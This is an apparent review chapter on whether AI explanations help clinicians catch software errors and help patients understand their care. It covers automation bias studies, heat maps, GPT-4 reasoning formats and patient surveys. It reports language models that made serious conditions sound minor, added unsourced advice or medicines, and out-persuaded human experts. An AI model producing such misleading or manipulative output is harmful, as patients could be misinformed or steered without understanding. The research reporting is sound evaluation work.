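The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

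Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the experts gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to hospitals, because the AI was simulated, nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong, and no patient depended on the answers. Radiologists may also defer to any confident source. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

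Software can also mislead clinicians when it raises no alarm. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually high number of errors. This kind of mistake is especially hard for an explanation to prevent, because a heat map may draw attention to a false alarm, but without an alarm the radiologist may have nothing to look at.

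Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. This difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant, so the heat maps may have helped slightly, but they did not undo the harm.

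### Heat maps and highlighted evidence since 2023

Later studies give little reason to be more optimistic about heat maps. Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed in May 2026, only 11 considered whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions, and only six explicitly tested this. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The two that found a benefit used designs meant to slow clinicians down or challenge them.

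In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians went along with the software 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. They were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest display. The study with mixed results found that explanations made clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions.

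Six studies are very few, and some had ten participants or fewer. A larger experiment, which the review discusses separately because it used hand-designed explanations, had a similar result. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, which may be one reason the explanations did not help.

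*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a preprint (a paper released before peer review), looked beyond imaging and included only studies with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen of these studies measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. In three studies, explanations increased automation bias, making clinicians more likely to accept the software's wrong recommendations. These mixed results suggest that it is too early for an overall verdict for or against explanations.

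In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Participants first answered alone, then saw the software's heat map, and finally saw its diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The software was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

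| Group | Software's diagnosis | Accuracy alone | After heat map | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers | Right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers | Wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the software was wrong, both groups became less accurate after seeing the heat map and even less accurate after seeing the diagnosis. When the software was right, the heat map did little to help. On examinations that really showed an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly after the heat map and recovered only once participants saw the diagnosis.

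However, each person read only three examinations, and 43% took part on a mobile phone, which may explain why many did little better than guessing. The drops in performance when the advice was wrong were also small compared with the variation between examinations. The study gives stronger evidence that these heat maps failed to expose errors than that they caused many new ones.

Highlighting text instead of images may not solve the problem. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis. It was meant to show clinicians the evidence before they decided, instead of justifying a prediction afterwards. Twenty-one clinicians each judged four real cases, two with the software and two without.

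Clinicians still in training made the correct diagnosis 68.75% of the time when the software was right and never when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians did slightly better when it was wrong (66.67%) than when it was right (56.25%). These percentages imply only about ten decisions under wrong advice, so one or two different answers would have changed them a lot. This study is also a preprint. The underlining didn't prevent the trainees' errors, but no group saw the suggested diagnosis without it, so the study can't show whether it made the wrong suggestions more persuasive.

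### Step-by-step reasoning

A language model can explain its answer in words that a radiologist can check against the scan, even if the explanation doesn't accurately describe how the model reached that answer. The most encouraging result for explanations comes from a randomised experiment with such a model, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 101 US radiologists assessed 20 cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in their diagnoses rather than choosing from a list.

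One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
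| Five alternatives | 65% for the top answer | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. For the lists, "followed" means that the radiologist gave the top answer.

Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points over no support (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher than with the diagnosis alone and 9.7 points higher than with a list of five possible diagnoses. The poor result for the lists is surprising because doctors learn to consider alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. In three of the seven cases where the top answer was wrong, the correct diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the five options may have seemed complete,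 so radiologists stopped looking for others.

They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the lists. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw little or no explanation. The gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice measures how well they distinguished between the two. This gap was 60 to 64 percentage points for step-by-step reasoning and somewhere between 51 and 65 for the diagnosis alone, so the reasoning did not clearly improve it. For the lists, the gap was at most 24 points.

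Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 80%, from 75% for the plain diagnosis, and the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. Radiologists could therefore have improved by agreeing with it more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate these effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with either other format. But when they kept only the cases where correctness was the same in all formats, the reasoning had no significant benefit. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning, 95.8% with the lists and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. This second comparison is fairer in one way, but it leaves out the cases where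 the formats differed most. Radiologists were so accurate on the remaining cases that GPT-4 was probably right in most of them, so these cases provide little evidence about whether explanations help radiologists catch its errors.

GPT-4 is also an old model. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to notice, and radiologists who rarely see errors may stop looking for them. The experiment shows that the format of an explanation can matter a great deal, but not that radiologists who read the model's reasoning are better at rejecting wrong answers than those who see only the answer.

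### When the explanation itself is wrong

Seeing an explanation might make clinicians more accurate, whatever it contains. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their software recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the ten factors that contributed most, such as recent blood sugar readings and earlier doses. They had used doctors' feedback to remove explanations that contradicted medical knowledge.

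Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 past cases, first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the recommended dose and its explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. Their average error, measured against doses set by three specialists, fell from 1.14 units without AI to 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation as well. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and the clinicians were by then seeing the same cases for the third time. Most of the overall improvement came from the four junior clinicians.

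The researchers then replaced the explanations for ten cases with false ones, which they made by shuffling the factors and their contributions. Experts checked that the false explanations made no medical sense, and the clinicians didn't know about the change. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians.

This suggests that the clinicians read the explanations and responded to what they contained. That is good if the explanations are sound, but a bad explanation can undermine a good recommendation. A hospital should therefore test the explanations as well as the doses. The result is hard to interpret more precisely because the study's score combines accuracy with confidence. A clinician who noticed the nonsense and kept the correct dose, but became less sure of it, could lower the explanation's score even though the patient would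 get the same insulin.

The experiment also leaves the main question open. It tested wrong explanations, not whether a good explanation would expose a wrong dose.

### Trust, confidence and accuracy

Many studies measure how clinicians feel about explanations rather than what they do with them. Clinicians' trust in the software and confidence in their own decisions can each rise without any change in accuracy. Even accuracy can rise without appropriate reliance, as in the invented example of the 1,000 nodules.

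*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians used a tool that shows how a patient's risk has changed over time, which factors influenced it, and what a language model recommends. They felt significantly more confident with the tool and found the work less demanding, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as before. Less demanding work helps busy doctors, but the added confidence may be bad for patients, because a doctor who is surer of the same diagnosis has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

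In the autism study, clinicians were also confident both when the software was right and when it was wrong. They were right in 57% of cases with the software and 67% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A survey of their opinions alone would have made the tool look like a success, because they were confident and 90% said they had learned to use it quickly.

Low trust doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In the radiography study, students' average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 on a scale of 0 to 5, and qualified radiographers' from 3.9 to 3.2. The drop was sensible, given how often the software was wrong. Students still changed their minds more often than radiographers did, and when the software was wrong, they ended up less accurate than they had been without it.

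In the 51-study review, the results depended on which outcome was measured. Among studies that measured each outcome explicitly, 25 of 33 found that explanations helped clinicians understand the software, 24 of 33 found that they increased trust, and 20 of 22 found that clinicians considered them useful. Only two of six found that explanations made decisions safer. Clinicians' reports of their own understanding can also be misleading, since 27 ophthalmologists in one study often overestimated how well they had understood the software's output.

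Ud Din and colleagues' strongest evidence for example-based explanations has the same problem. It comes from an experiment in which 118 people who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heat map. Most of the measured benefits were in trust, satisfaction and understanding. The experiment shows that people like such explanations, but it does not show that the explanations help a radiologist reject a false alarm.

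The imbalance extends beyond imaging. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) observe that most evaluations focus on understanding, trust and performance. Only five of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together, and only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for "appropriate trust" instead of more trust. If a manufacturer advertises that 90% of doctors trust its explanations, a hospital still most needs to know how often those doctors accept a wrong output.

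### Remedies for over-reliance

One remedy is for clinicians to decide before seeing the software's advice, as the woman's radiologist did. This gives the patient a first reading the software can't have influenced, and it lets the hospital see when the software changed the clinician's mind. But wrong advice can still mislead clinicians who do this. Everyone in the radiography study answered alone first, and the students' accuracy still fell from 59.0% to 49.4% when the software was wrong.

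Deciding first may also have a drawback. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that clinicians performed better when they saw the recommendation before making their own assessment. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic programs that similarly found suggestions helped most before doctors had formed a hypothesis and made little difference later. If clinicians stick to their first opinion, they resist good advice as well as bad. If the software is usually right, this could lower average accuracy even while preventing some serious mistakes. None of this research reports how the order affects clinicians' performance when the advice is wrong, so a hospital that has radiologists read the scan first is relying partly on common sense.

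Software can also show how certain its output is. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of this approach. In one, showing certainty improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because they deferred to the software. In the other, explanations helped experts when certainty was low but did not help non-experts.

Showing the software's certainty more prominently helps only if the stated certainty is accurate. The scores at the woman's hospital are too high for its patients, so displaying them this way could make matters worse. Rainey and colleagues' software rated one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence.

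A third approach makes clinicians compare and argue instead of simply agreeing with the software. Federico Cabitza and colleagues designed both tools that improved safety in the 51-study review. One gave clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis. Ten clinicians made more accurate diagnoses with it than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched the software's reliability. The other tool showed similar past cases instead of a heat map. It raised the accuracy of 16 readers from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most clearly.

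For the woman's nodule, such a tool might contrast the spiky edge with any features that suggest a harmless scar, or show past nodules of both kinds. The radiologist would then decide which comparison fits better. This seems more promising than another heat map, because the radiologist already knows where the nodule is and needs to judge what it is. But these were small studies from one research group, and always presenting evidence for both sides could also lead a radiologist to abandon a correct diagnosis. Larger trials should report how often that happens.

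Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to introduce, but the evidence for it is weak. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half then received language model advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the half whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the physicians from the errors. Jackson and colleagues also found that knowing more about AI either did not affect performance or made it worse.

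Sánchez suggests that it matters how easily a clinician can check the output. During a colonoscopy, the doctor can immediately look at a spot the software has marked. Checking a language model's diagnosis of a complicated illness may take as much thought as making the diagnosis. This could explain why access to GPT-4 barely changed the scores of 50 physicians on difficult written cases (76% with it and 74% without), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the woman's case, where the radiologist can easily see whether the software has marked a blood vessel by mistake but can't easily tell whether a score of 0.55 should have been 0.35.

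### What happens in real care

Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments in which no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Only four of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review tested explanations in real or nearly real care, with mixed results. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays of patients who might have COVID-19 but did not change their diagnoses. At three other centres, software that explained its readings of neck artery scans in real time significantly improved clinicians' assessments. The review found no study that measured whether explanations improved patients' health.

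Large trials show that software can help clinicians. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, summarised by Sánchez, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard practice of two radiologists reading each mammogram. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. This is much stronger evidence of benefit than any experiment on explanations can provide. But the trial compared two ways of organising screening, not software with and without explanations, and it doesn't show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

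Clinicians may also get worse at checking the software after using it. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Different patients or other changes over time might account for some of the fall, and nobody knows whether it lasted. If the doctors did lose skill, even the software's most convincing explanation would be of limited use, because they would have less knowledge of their own to compare it with.

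Some errors are also invisible to a clinician who sees one patient at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Even if each alert had listed sensible reasons, such as fever and a fast pulse, a doctor would still not have known how rarely the alerts were right.

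The woman's radiologist has the same difficulty. Each alarm concerns a real nodule that may well look suspicious, so the radiologist couldn't tell from any heat map that most alarms for women are false. The hospital could learn this only by comparing its alarms with patients' eventual diagnoses.

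## What explanations do for patients

A patient can sometimes notice a mistake that her radiologist can't, such as a wrong smoking history in her record, and only she knows how much she dreads a needle biopsy of her lung. Explanations that helped patients bring this knowledge into a decision would be useful even if they did little to help clinicians catch the software's errors. However, most research on patients measures their opinions. Fewer studies test whether an explanation leaves people better informed, and even fewer test whether it changes their care. Some experiments recruited online volunteers instead of patients.

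### What people want to be told

In a Pew Research Center survey published in August 2026, 72% of US adults thought it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them when AI plays a part in their care. For specific tasks, 81% wanted to be told when AI analyses scans or makes a diagnosis, 72% when it takes notes during an appointment, and 56% when it schedules one. People evidently care more about uses that could affect their treatment.

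About half of respondents (53%) also thought they had little or no say over whether providers use AI in their care. Most (63%) wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with what they had. Only 16% reported that a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure. Fewer than a quarter of that 16% thought they understood very well how the provider had used it. Pew had no medical records to compare with these answers, so nobody knows how many people who answered "no" were mistaken.

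These figures are about disclosure and choice, and a hospital can offer both without explaining the model. The question about having more say was also about whether providers use AI, not which treatment a patient receives.

Interviews give a better idea of what patients would do with the software's output. For *Patients' Views on AI for Risk Prediction in Shared Decision-Making*, Gould, Dowsey and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people who had had knee replacement surgery at an Australian hospital. The patients thought AI could inform their decision but should not dictate it, and they expected that nobody would use it to deny them an operation they needed. Some thought a personal prediction could help them convince a surgeon to operate, a use that questions about trust would miss. Twenty interviews can't show how common these views are.

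### Would patients give up accuracy to understand the software?

Most patients seem to prefer AI they can understand to AI that is more accurate. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey on this question, collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. One question offered a choice between AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and a clearly comprehensible decision path, and AI with "a higher accuracy" but an incomprehensible path. Of the 12,563 patients who answered, 70.2% chose the comprehensible system, ranging from 62.8% in Asia to 80.8% in South America.

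A study of citizens' juries in the UK, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss it before voting, had the opposite result. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) reports that when van der Veer and colleagues made jurors choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, 86% to 92% chose accuracy for health care. Outside health care, in areas such as criminal justice, jurors leaned toward explainability.

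Hekler and Buettner conclude that preferences depend heavily on context. That is probably true, but the wording of the questions may explain much of the conflict. Patients in the 43-country survey did not know how much accuracy they would lose. The comprehensible system had "a high degree of accuracy", so they could reasonably assume the loss would be small.

The amount of accuracy lost matters a great deal. The software at the woman's hospital classifies 90% of nodules correctly. An opaque replacement that was right 91% of the time would prevent 10 errors per 1,000 nodules, while one that was right 97% of the time would prevent 70. A patient could, without contradicting herself, keep the software she understands over the first replacement but give it up for the second.

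The question also did not specify who should be able to understand the decision path. A patient might have chosen the comprehensible system because she wanted to follow the reasoning herself or because she wanted her doctor to be able to check it, and these two purposes call for different software.

Deliberation may also have made a difference. Jurors had time to consider what a missed disease would mean for a patient, whereas someone filling in a form in a waiting room may have spent only a few seconds on the question. In the 43-country survey, 72% of patients had little or no knowledge of AI. Jurors' answers also depend on the evidence the organisers choose to present, so discussion doesn't always improve them. Their votes are still better evidence than the survey of what people prefer after considering the trade-offs, but the survey is a better guide to actual patients' first reactions.

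### Why a conjoint survey can rank explainability first

Hekler and Buettner also describe a survey of dermatology patients by Haggenmüller and colleagues, in which explainability had a relative importance of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy only 20.6%. It was a conjoint survey, in which people compare imaginary products that differ in several features, and researchers work out from their answers how much each feature matters. The usual measure of importance for feature j is

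importance of j = (uⱼ,best − uⱼ,worst) / Σ over all features k of (uₖ,best − uₖ,worst)

Here u is how much a version of the feature adds to the product's appeal. The numerator is the difference in appeal between the best and worst versions the researchers included, so the result depends on which versions they chose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that for one patient a full explanation adds 1.3 to a system's appeal compared with no explanation, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.1, and all other features together account for 2.7.

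| Accuracy levels in the survey | Difference in appeal from accuracy | Importance of explainability | Importance of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 95% | 1.0 | 26% | 20% |
| 75% to 95% | 2.0 | 22% | 33% |

The patient's preferences are the same in both rows, but explainability ranks first in one survey and accuracy in the other. A ranking like the one from dermatology therefore applies only to the differences in accuracy and explainability that the patients compared. It can't show that patients generally value explanations more than correct diagnoses.

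In the same dermatology research, 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached a decision. Some of them might be satisfied if only their clinician could, so the share who insist on understanding the software themselves may be lower.

A study by Benda and colleagues, which Hekler and Buettner also cite, did state how accurate the systems were. When an unexplainable system was more than 98% accurate, 57.8% of participants were uncomfortable with it, compared with 76.6% when it was 90% accurate. But a patient can be uncomfortable with an opaque system and still choose it over a less accurate one, just as she can dislike needles and agree to a biopsy.

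The strongest evidence on the general public comes from Germany. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed a random sample of 3,030 people. Each participant judged imaginary hospital AI systems that varied in reliability, transparency, cost and independence from human staff. Differences in reliability explained up to 10.5% of the variation in people's answers, compared with up to 4% for transparency, 1.5% for cost and 1.3% for independence. People still strongly disapproved of systems whose results nobody could trace. The percentages also depend on which versions of each feature the researchers included, but the sample represents the population much better than waiting-room volunteers do.

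People also want a doctor to be in charge. Kühne and colleagues describe a Danish conjoint survey by Ploug and others in which the most important factor in choosing a hospital was that physicians had ultimate responsibility for diagnosis and treatment planning, followed by explainability. In the 43-country survey, 72.9% wanted AI and physicians to diagnose together, with physicians making the final decision, and only 6.6% wanted physicians to work without AI.

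Most patients seem to want an accurate system and a doctor who can explain the result. The 70.2% figure is therefore not evidence that patients would accept more missed cancers in return for software they can understand.

Busch and colleagues also asked patients how AI should balance missed diagnoses against false alarms, a question that may matter more to the woman with the nodule. Of the patients who answered, 46.5% preferred AI that misses almost no diagnoses but often gives false alarms, 36.3% preferred AI that almost never gives a false alarm but sometimes misses a diagnosis, and 17.2% wanted a balance. Although patients disagree about this, the hospital applies the same threshold of 0.5 to every patient.

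### Feeling informed

*Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids* (Hassan, Slight and colleagues, 2024) covers 26 studies of tools that give patients personal risk estimates or recommendations to discuss with a clinician. Patients generally said the tools were easy to understand and use. But the review was about perceptions, so it can't show how often patients who found a tool easy had understood it correctly.

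One of these tools estimated women's risk of breast cancer over the next five years and suggested preventive measures. All 21 participants called it helpful and acceptable, but nine wanted clearer information with less jargon. Reporting only the first result would have hidden a serious problem. In a study of 48 patients, 60% felt that an app for assessing photographs of skin lesions would speed up diagnosis, but 85% worried about its accuracy without a physical examination.

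The review may also be less informative about modern AI than its title suggests. As Gould and colleagues point out, researchers often use the term "AI" for quite simple prediction tools. Patients may find a chart from such a tool much easier to follow than an explanation of an image model.

Trust is an even less reliable sign that an explanation has worked. Suppose the woman assumes that the software is nearly always right, and the radiologist then tells her that only 21 of every 100 alarms for women turn out to be cancer. She should now trust the alarm less. A hospital that judged explanations by how much they increased trust would count this one as a failure, and might rate a vague leaflet about "advanced AI" more highly.

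### When researchers tested lay readers

In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) measured performance instead of opinions. In spring 2019 they recruited 4,302 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read a sentence from a radiology report and decided whether it described something normal or abnormal. One group worked alone, another saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation listed the words that influenced the model most, such as "normal" and "clear" in a sentence about an ear canal and eardrum.

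Three people in each condition judged every sentence, and the researchers counted the majority answer. Explanations helped most with sentences that the group without AI got wrong.

| Sentences that people without AI got wrong | Correct with prediction only | Correct with prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model was right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| The model was wrong | 25% | 50% |

The bottom row is the most encouraging result for patients, because it suggests that lay readers can use an explanation to reject a wrong output. Genc and colleagues suggest that this was possible because some explanations of wrong predictions listed words such as "left" or "canal" as signs of an abnormal finding. Readers don't need medical training to see that "left" is not a disease, so they may have reread the sentence.

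However, the experiment compared people who worked alone with different people who saw predictions, so it doesn't show anyone actually changing their mind. The majority without AI was wrong in only 184 cases, and the model was right in most of those, so the figures of 25% and 50% are based on few sentences. Explanations made no significant difference for sentences that people had got right without help, but that comparison combines right and wrong predictions. It therefore can't show whether a persuasive explanation would lead a reader to abandon a correct answer, which is the greater danger for a patient.

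The explanations also mattered much less than whether the model was right, and people mostly followed the model with or without an explanation. In the researchers' main analysis, an explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5 (e^0.431), while a correct prediction multiplied them by about 10 (e^2.320).

The paper is inconsistent about when explanations help. The abstract says they are more effective when the model is confident, but in the regression results they had a significant benefit when the model's confidence was low (coefficient 0.686) and almost none when it was high (0.053). If the regression is right, explanations helped when people most needed to think for themselves.

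This task was also far easier than the woman's. Participants could read the sentence they had to judge, and it contained the answer. She can't tell from her scan whether the nodule is malignant, and a warm patch on a heat map wouldn't strike her as obviously silly, as "left" would. She would be in a similar position to the participants only if the explanation mentioned something she knows about, such as her smoking history.

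### Language models as explainers

Patients increasingly see their test results and notes online before anyone has explained them, and can ask a language model for a plain version. The simplest benefit is that the text becomes easier to read. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, 2026) tested an app that uses GPT-4o to rewrite medical notes for adults, teenagers, children or carers, in a friendly, informative or reassuring tone. Across 210 rewrites of ten notes, the average reading level fell from US school grade 10.6 to 7.6, which is still above the sixth-grade level the American Medical Association recommends for patients.

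The grade comes from the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which counts words and syllables:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A better readability score doesn't mean that the patient will be better informed. "The scan shows a nodule that may or may not be malignant" has 12 words and 15 syllables, which gives it a readability grade of 3.8. "The scan shows that you have cancer" has 7 words and 8 syllables, which gives it a grade of 0.6. The second sentence is easier to read, but it would be false for a patient with such a nodule.

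Lamb asked 54 online participants factual questions, such as which medicine a doctor had added, and 98.1% of their answers were correct. In 70% of responses, participants preferred the app's version to the original notes. But no comparison group saw only the original notes, so it's unclear how much the app helped participants answer correctly. Two-thirds of the participants had been to university, and although 74% reported a chronic condition, the notes weren't about their own care. GPT-4o had also written the original notes, which were probably tidier than a busy doctor's.

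Lamb then had 15 people with healthcare backgrounds judge ten of the rewritten notes. They raised a possible safety concern in 19 of 150 ratings, or 12.7%. Nine of the ten notes received at least one warning, but the reviewers often disagreed about which notes were a problem, so 12.7% is not the share of notes that were unsafe. Most concerns were that a note made a serious condition sound minor or added general advice the doctor had not given. Lamb, a medical writer at the company Medcopywriter, was the study's only author and recruited some of the reviewers through professional contacts, so independent tests would be more convincing.

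The explanation that worried most reviewers was a reassuring one for a carer, about falls caused by a drop in blood pressure on standing up. A similar problem could easily arise with the nodule. An app set to "reassuring" could open with the fact that most alarms for women are false and give the repeat scan only a brief mention. The woman might then decide that she didn't need follow-up.

Other tools have made more serious mistakes. Lamb cites a 2024 study by Stanceski and colleagues, in which AI-written discharge instructions were easier to read but raised safety concerns in 18% of cases. Some listed medicines that did not appear in the source material. Jeblick and colleagues asked radiologists to check radiology reports that ChatGPT had simplified. The radiologists considered them largely correct and complete, but found some wrong or potentially harmful statements. The studies used different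 error measures and older models, so their figures shouldn't be treated as the error rate of a current chatbot. But they show that people need to check the content of a simplified report separately from its style.

Lamb recommends comparing each explanation with the original note before anyone shares it, but the patients who most need an explanation are the least able to do this reliably. The model may also produce a different explanation each time. With the same note and settings, the reading level typically varied by almost a grade between attempts.

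Fluent text can also persuade a patient without informing her. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A hospital that wants more patients to accept biopsies should judge its chatbot by whether patients who choose the repeat scan understand their options as well as those who choose the biopsy, rather than by how many agree to the biopsy.

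A patient who has talked to a chatbot may get more out of her appointment. Di Palma and colleagues describe a proposal by Hack and colleagues that better-prepared patients may prompt clinicians to explain their decisions more fully, though Hack and colleagues stress that this is a hypothesis. The benefit is plausible and doesn't require the chatbot to explain the hospital's software, since a patient could ask it which questions to put to her radiologist. The opposite could also happen if a fluent but wrong answer has already shaped what she expects, because the radiologist then has to correct the mistake before discussing the choice.

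### What changes in the consultation

An explanation can leave a patient well informed without affecting her care. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI predictions would lead doctors and patients to discuss treatment sooner. The PRIMA-AI trial, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, included 76 people whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. If a transplant fails, the patient may have to choose between types of dialysis, another transplant and palliative care. The choice depends heavily on what she values, so it helps to discuss it before an emergency.

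For 36 of the patients, doctors could open a page in the health record that showed the risk of the transplant failing within a year. The page marked the risk as low, medium or high and listed contributing factors. Doctors could show the page to patients, and the researchers had advised doctors to consider discussing the options if the risk was high. The other 40 patients received usual care.

After a year, 39% of patients in the AI group and 40% in the other group reported a conversation about their options. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how involved patients felt in decisions, how they rated their relationship with their doctor or how distressed they were. The model predicted well. If we picked one patient whose transplant failed within the year and one whose transplant didn't, the model would have given the first a higher risk about 92% of the time.

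The lack of effect is most likely because doctors rarely looked at the predictions. One doctor reported using the tool at every relevant visit, but the others used it at 30% of visits or fewer. Some saw no immediate use for the score or had no time, and others said that it was in a separate tab and didn't alert them to high risks. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about what a good explanation would do for patients, because most of them probably never heard one.

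The study was also too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The researchers had planned for 122 patients and expected only 10% to 15% of those in usual care to have the conversation. They estimated that the tool multiplied the odds of a conversation by 0.96, but the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 2.64. If 40% of patients have the conversation without AI, the interval is compatible with about 18% to 64% having it with AI.

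At the start of the trial, 48% of the 71 patients who answered wanted to make the final choice of treatment themselves, 44% wanted to share it with their doctor, and only 8% wanted the doctor to decide. On average, doctors led the decisions slightly more than patients wanted. A risk score in the doctor's software gives patients no direct way to gain more say.

Other trials suggest that what accompanies a prediction matters. In a cancer trial by Manz and colleagues, which Osmanodja and colleagues describe, software predicted which patients were at high risk of dying. Clinicians received weekly lists of these patients, emails comparing how often they and their colleagues discussed serious illness, and text messages before appointments. The clinicians had more conversations about serious illness, and fewer patients received cancer drugs in the last two weeks of life. Time in hospice and use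 of intensive care did not change. The reminders may have mattered as much as the predictions.

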